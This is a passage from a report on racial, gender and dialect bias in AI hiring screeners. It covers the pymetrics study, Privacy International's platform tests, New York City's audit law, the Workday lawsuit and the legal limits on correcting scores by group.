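Some participants took an implicit association test before choosing applicants, and others took it afterwards. The test measured how quickly they sorted words and pictures, to see whether they associated White people with high status. Employers sometimes use similar tests in bias training. Taking the test first raised the preference for Black and Hispanic applicants in high-status jobs by about 13%. The overall interaction between task order and job status was significant, but none of the individual comparisons was.

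For Asian applicants, the change was a 12.6% decrease in low-status jobs, which also runs against the stereotype but does not help those applying for such jobs. There was also no significant evidence that taking the test first made people less likely to follow the model. Employers therefore have little reason to expect such a test to protect applicants from a biased screener.

The model's recommendations influenced even participants who distrusted them. For high-status jobs, participants who rated the recommendations as poor were 44.6% less likely to select a majority of White candidates when the model recommended only non-White candidates than when it made no recommendation. Warning reviewers that the screener may be wrong could therefore change their stated opinions of it more than their choices. Slower review might help, but the experiment did not test this because every participant had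 four minutes.

Recruiters may behave differently when they can look beyond the model's list. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) examined the use of candidate recommendations on a recruitment platform and measured gender fairness with a ratio, where higher is fairer. The recommendations alone scored at most 0.699, while the candidates recruiters chose from them scored 0.791. The ratio was 0.813 when recruiters skipped the recommendations and searched for themselves, and higher still when they used both.

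Review improved fairness on this platform but preserved most of the bias in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues. Recruiters on the platform could search for more candidates and consider real differences in experience, and fairness was measured by gender instead of race. But recruiters who use recommendations may fill different jobs from those who skip them, so the comparison doesn't establish that the recommendations caused the improvement. A stronger test would randomly assign recruiters to see the recommendations immediately, after recording their own choice, or not at all.

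### Correcting only the score

Correcting the score can improve the final decision, because reviewers in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues followed balanced recommendations as well as biased ones. But it can also create a gap if it removes a bias that was offsetting another. Suppose a chatbot's wording lowers women's scores by two points and the screener adds two points for women's names, so there is no overall gap. If the employer redacts the names or edits the model's activations so that names have no effect, women end up two points behind.

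This could happen in practice, because several recent models slightly favour women's names and ChatGPT gave women less experience when it wrote their resumes. In other occupations, the wording and the screener may both disadvantage women, in which case correcting the screener would remove only part of the gap. The employer can't control which chatbot an applicant uses. Putting every resume into a standard form would reduce differences in style, but it can't restore a project the chatbot left out.

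To measure the combined effect, a researcher could give a chatbot the same career facts under different names, pass the resumes through the employer's screener and summary tool, and have recruiters choose whom to interview. The researcher could then measure each step's contribution by replacing one step at a time with a neutral version, such as using the same wording for everyone, assigning scores from the known facts, or giving recruiters the resumes without a summary. No experiment described here tested the whole sequence with human recruiters.

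## Records and audits of hiring systems in use

Experiments with invented applicants can isolate the effect of a name or a phrase, but they can't show how many real people a screener turns away. Employers and their suppliers hold records that could show this but rarely share them. Most of what outsiders know comes from one large dataset, a few tests of commercial products and the audits that New York City requires.

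### Four million applications to one vendor

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed the records of pymetrics, a company that screens applicants for employers. From December 2018 to December 2022, about 3.4 million people sent 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. The system did not read resumes or use a language model. For each role, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff from random people in its database. The model then recommended the applicants who played more like the staff.

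Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest rate is 90% of the highest, which passes the four-fifths rule. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier reported a similar result. Bommasani and colleagues then examined each position separately. They counted a position as having adverse impact on a group if the group's rate failed the four-fifths rule and the difference was statistically significant after correcting for testing hundreds of positions. By this standard, 10.6% of positions had adverse impact on Black applicants and 5.3% on Asian applicants. Those positions received 25.87% of all applications from Black applicants and 14.74% of those from Asian applicants, respectively.

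Those last two figures count applications sent to such positions, not applications that failed because of bias. The researchers' own summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, gives them as shares of applicants, but in the paper, 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one such position. If the models had recommended Black and Asian applicants for those positions at the same rate as the most successful group, about 40,800 more applications would have passed.

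The study had no independent measure of ability, so it can't show how many of the rejected applicants would have done the job well. It also had no record of whom these employers would have chosen without pymetrics. The data therefore don't establish the summary's claim that such tools increase racial bias.

The size of these gaps is weak evidence about resume screeners, and we can't use the data to measure how a dialect or a club membership affects a model's output. But the games contained no names, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model before releasing it. Large differences between groups can evidently arise even when there is nothing to redact. The audits also found that pooled figures can hide disparities and that the same people can be rejected everywhere they apply. Both findings should apply to any vendor with many clients, whatever kind of data its software uses.

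### How pooling hides a disparity

Suppose that a vendor screens applicants for two jobs.

| | Black applicants who pass | White applicants who pass | Black rate ÷ White rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 10 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Job B | 60 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 1.20 |
| Both jobs | 70 of 200 | 70 of 200 | 1.00 |

The pooled rates are equal, yet job A clearly fails the four-fifths rule. (Job B passes, since the White rate is 83% of the Black rate.)

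Pooling results across jobs can also create a disparity that no single job has. Suppose a screen passes 10% of every group for job A and 50% for job B. If 150 of 200 Black applicants apply for job A and the rest for job B, while 150 of 200 White applicants apply for job B and the rest for job A, the pooled pass rates are 20% for Black applicants and 40% for White applicants. The ratio is 0.5, although the two groups have equal pass rates within each job.

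Testing each job separately avoids both errors but leaves less data for each test. Bommasani and colleagues used the statistic

*z* = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) / √[ *p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂) ]

where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the two groups' selection rates, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of applicants, and *p* is the selection rate for both groups together. A *z* of at least 1.96 is significant. Job A in the table has a *z* of 1.98, so it only just qualifies. With 5 of 50 and 10 of 50 passing, the rates would be the same but *z* would be 1.40. An employer with few applicants per job could therefore have a serious disparity that this test doesn't detect. One solution is to group similar jobs, though the pymetrics data show the risk in that too, because grouping positions by broad occupation hid most of the disparities.

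### When one vendor serves many employers

Applicants who fail at one company normally hope for a different judgment at the next. The pymetrics system reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, and 42 of its models served more than one company. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation, as did 4% of those who applied to ten. As a rough comparison, if each application independently had the average 41.8% chance of failure, about 3% of people would fail all four applications and fewer than one in 5,000 would fail all ten.

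Bommasani and colleagues attribute the excess of total rejections to employers' shared dependence on one vendor. As evidence, they reanalysed the field experiment by Kline and colleagues, in which many separate employers judged fictitious applicants, and found that applicants were rejected by every employer about as often as independent decisions would produce. But Kline and colleagues designed their applicants to be about equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ in ability, and someone with weak qualifications would be rejected repeatedly even by ten unconnected recruiters. People who succeed also tend to stop applying, which leaves more unsuccessful people among those with ten applications. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the excess comes from the shared vendor.

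The researchers also ran 939 applicants through 495 of the models, and at least 52 models recommended each applicant. But when the simulation limited applicants to positions similar to those they had chosen, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of rejection from every position below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether a shared algorithm shuts more people out of work than separate ones do. Suppose five employers each hire one person, using five algorithms that each rank a different person first. Someone whom all five rank second gets no job. If the employers had shared one ranking and hired in turn, the person ranked second would have got the second job. This argument is good when employers work down a list until they fill their vacancies, but weaker when they reject everyone below a fixed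 cutoff, because every employer sharing the ranking and cutoff would reject a person just below it.

Several vendors can build resume screeners on the same language model. Bommasani and colleagues warn that such shared components could make different companies' systems reject the same people. Random variation in a model's scores would counteract this by giving the same applicant different results, but that inconsistency is also a problem.

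### Identical CVs with different scores

In January and February 2026, the campaign group Privacy International tested free trials of two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria. According to *Humanless Resources*, which the group published in July, its staff created ten identical adverts for a legal officer and ten for a technologist, then sent the same CV to each. On Talenteria, the legal officer's scores ranged from 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10, and the technologist's from 1.9 to 3.3. Manatal scored these CVs more consistently, giving eight of the ten technologist applications a match of 28%. But it gave a ChatGPT-written technologist CV scores of both 55% and 78%.

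An employer who set Talenteria's cutoff at 6 would have rejected two of the ten identical legal officers. When the staff set such a cutoff on new adverts, the platform applied it inconsistently, rejecting two technologists who scored 2.83 but not others with the same score.

This test shows how unstable a commercial product's scores can be. A name-swap audit with only one CV under each name could find a gap of more than a point and a half by chance. The test could not reveal bias against a group, because it never varied the applicant's name or any other group marker.

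Both platforms also rated CVs written by ChatGPT above those written by people, even when the ChatGPT CVs contained unfilled placeholders for the applicant's degree. Privacy International's *Technical Annex* (2026) explains that the staff had pasted the whole advert into ChatGPT, so these CVs may have rated higher because they repeated its wording. The largest reported difference on Talenteria, 3.67 points, is between the best ChatGPT score and the worst human one, so it overstates the typical advantage.

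Manatal did not reply, but Talenteria (2026) accepted that scores can vary and that a CV tailored to an advert may appear to match it better. Talenteria has since replaced OpenAI's GPT-4 generation of models with the GPT-5 family, based its scoring more closely on each job's requirements and let recruiters override scores. It releases a new version about once a month, so the results may not describe the current product. Any audit of a system updated this often has the same limit, and one that an employer repeats only once a year could be a dozen versions out of date.

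Other outside tests cover general chatbots more than specialised recruitment products. *Fairness Is Not Enough* tested eight widely used AI platforms and found that some appeared neutral between groups only because they could not distinguish good candidates from bad ones.

Some companies publish their own audits. The *AI Transparency Statement* from PageUp, a recruitment software supplier, describes monthly tests for bias by sex, race and the two combined. These tests are far more frequent than the law requires, but the statement does not list age, disability or language. The audit method that Yashwant and colleagues developed at ManpowerGroup includes all three. Its reports grade each result against a strict threshold for researchers and a more relaxed one for executives and lawyers, so a reader who sees only a "pass" needs to know which threshold it refers to.

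### What New York City makes employers measure

Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, forbids employers in New York City from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has examined the tool within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) explain that the auditor must calculate each group's selection rate if the tool selects people, or the share of each group that scores above the median if it gives scores. The auditor then calculates the same ratio that the four-fifths rule uses, for sex, race and combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum for this ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool.

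The median can be a poor guide to who gets an interview. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above it, so the ratio of their rates is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 and 16 of those are men, women's selection rate is a quarter of men's. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, criticised this measure before the law took effect because it ignores differences elsewhere in the range of scores.

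Gerchick and colleagues found 116 audits published up to early November 2024, and 53% of them had at least one ratio below 0.8. But auditors may pool data from several employers and from different jobs, which can cause the error in the two-job example. The published results for some employers seemed to come from the same analysis, so a job seeker often couldn't tell whether an audit included any of a particular employer's applicants. Auditors may also use test data if there are too few real records. One audit used scores from a random number generator, so an applicant could learn nothing about the tool from it.

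Missing information is an even more common problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex. If *x* people are missing this information, a group's true selection rate could be anywhere in the range

selected / (applied + *x*) ≤ true rate ≤ (selected + *x*) / (applied + *x*)

where "selected" and "applied" count only the known members of the group. Suppose the tool selects 45 of 100 applicants known to be Black and 50% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.9. If another 50 applicants did not state their race, the true ratio could be as low as 0.6 or as high as about 1.27. These limits assume that everyone with missing data belongs to one group, which is unlikely. On that assumption, 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.8. If the missing applicants instead resemble the known ones in race and sex, the figure is 28%.

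Many employers publish no audits of their hiring tools. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500. The rest may still have complied with the law, because employers have wide discretion to decide whether their tools fall under it. *Null Compliance* (2024) is named for this problem.

Enforcement has also been weak. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller called it "ineffective" in December 2025. The comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches, while the city had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The city promised to adopt most of the resulting recommendations. By November 2026, its enforcement agency had more money, more staff and a new data analysis division, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This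 in New York City* (2026) advised companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day (Mills, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, 2026). Stricter enforcement would produce more audits, but with the same gaps in what they measure.

### The lawsuit against Workday

In 2023, Derek Mobley, a Black job seeker, sued Workday, a large supplier of recruitment software, after more than 100 unsuccessful applications to companies that used its software. He alleges discrimination by race, age and disability. The judge has ruled that Workday can count as an employer under federal law because it does screening that its clients would otherwise do, according to Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers on the pymetrics study, told Dunham that the main legal risk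 still lies with the company that hires.

In June 2026 the judge also let claims under California law proceed because Workday has its headquarters there, as Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports. The ruling did not decide whether the software discriminates.

The current dispute is whether applicants can sue together. In May 2025, the court provisionally allowed people with age claims to join a collective action, and more than 15,000 did. The plaintiffs also want nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the judge to refuse those classes and break up the collective action. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its filings. Workday says that its clients make the decisions and switch its AI features on or off themselves, and that there is no evidence those features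 scored most of the people who joined the collective action. The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

Workday also argues that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that used a disputed feature and nearly 500 that did not. This is weak evidence for Workday, because most job applications end in rejection or silence, and a screener could double one group's risk of rejection without changing the kinds of outcome its members report. Comparing rejection rates for similar applicants with the feature on and off would be much more informative, but this would be difficult for age because the data Workday handed over do not include applicants' ages.

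### Rules in other states and in Europe

Other US states mostly hold employers liable for discrimination without prescribing a particular calculation. California's regulations on automated decision systems, in force since October 2025, require employers to keep the systems' data for four years. They also make an employer's bias testing, or lack of it, relevant evidence in a discrimination case. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI in hiring in ways that have a discriminatory effect and from using ZIP codes as a proxy for a protected group. Employers there must also tell applicants when they use AI. Neither state requires a published audit like New York City's. Mills reports that a Connecticut law in force since October 2026 prevents employers from citing their use of AI as a defence against a discrimination claim.

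Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that requires assessments of the risk of discrimination in hiring and other important decisions. The legislature later postponed the law's original start date of February 2026, so descriptions of the 2024 text may not match an employer's present duties.

The European Union's AI Act classifies systems that filter applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. Their developers will have to examine training data for bias and design the systems so that people can oversee them, but the Act sets no ratio like the one in the four-fifths rule. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment in force since July postponed them to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

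Data protection law already restricts important decisions that software makes alone. Privacy International quotes guidance from the UK regulator that the quality of human review helps determine whether a decision counts as automated. A hiring decision may therefore still count as automated if a recruiter approves every recommendation without reading the applications.

### Whether correcting for group membership is lawful

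In the United States, adding points to a disadvantaged group's scores is probably the riskiest way for an employer to remedy a disparity. Since 1991, Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination, has forbidden employers to adjust scores on employment-related tests, or use different cutoffs, because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It is debatable whether a resume score counts as such a test, but treating applicants differently because of their race or sex also risks violating the law's general ban on discrimination.

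In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven had discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because White candidates did much better than Black ones. The Supreme Court held that this was discrimination, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have been liable for using the results. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the court held that members of majority groups do not have to meet a higher standard of proof. A screener that over-corrects can therefore expose an employer to claims by men or White applicants, which courts must judge by the same standard as anyone else's.

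*Ricci* also leaves room for correction at an earlier stage. The court said that employers may consider, before they use a test, how to design it to be fair to people of every race. This makes the timing of a remedy important:

- Redaction, a job-related rubric and a lottery among tied applicants don't use anyone's group membership, so they carry the least risk. The same is true of an instruction to ignore demographics, but not of one to favour women.
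- Reweighting words and adversarial training use group data while the developer builds the screener. Every applicant then faces the same finished system, which fits the court's distinction fairly well.
- Affine concept editing is harder to classify. It applies one formula to everybody, but the size of each change depends on how strongly the model associates the text with a race or sex. A defender could call this removing race from the decision, while a critic could call it an adjustment based on race.

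Federal policy adds to the uncertainty. Bommasani and colleagues note that a 2025 executive order challenges liability for disparate impact, the doctrine under which a neutral practice can be unlawful because of its unequal effects. If that liability shrinks, employers will have less legal reason to correct a disparity, but correcting it by group will still be risky. Even under the existing doctrine, an employer can defend a practice that causes a disparity if the job requires it and no less discriminatory alternative would serve the same purpose.

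Britain's Equality Act lets an employer, in some circumstances, break a tie between equally qualified candidates by choosing the one from an underrepresented group, which is legally risky in the United States. The EU's AI Act lets developers process sensitive data such as ethnicity, under strict conditions, to detect and correct bias.

### Would a required audit detect dialect or proxy bias?

New York's audit could detect dialect bias only if the bias were large enough to show up in the figures for race. Suppose a screener advances 50% of applicants who write in standard English and 30% of equally qualified applicants whose answers include features of African American English. If a fifth of Black applicants and no White applicants use these features, the screener advances 46% of Black applicants and 50% of White applicants. The ratio of these two rates is 0.92, which looks fine, even though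 applicants who use the dialect advance at only 60% of the rate of everyone else.

Audits by race and sex could miss bias based on a marker that cuts across racial groups. A screener that favours expensive hobbies, for example, may disadvantage poorer applicants of every race without changing the ratios for race or sex. Broad racial categories also hide differences within them, so an audit that counts Indian and Chinese applicants together as Asian can't show whether a screener favours one group over the other. Auditors may also leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

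If a screener penalises a proxy for race, such as an address in a mostly Black neighbourhood, the impact ratio for race may fall, but the ratio can't show whether the address, the résumé's wording or a real difference in qualifications caused the drop. Illinois bans employers from using zip codes as a proxy for protected classes, but an employer can obey that ban and still use a model that reads the full address or infers the area from a school.

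None of the rules described here requires an auditor to rewrite an application in another dialect or change the clubs and schools it lists. An employer can run these tests voluntarily on the screener it uses, and the results could help explain any disparity in the records for a particular job.
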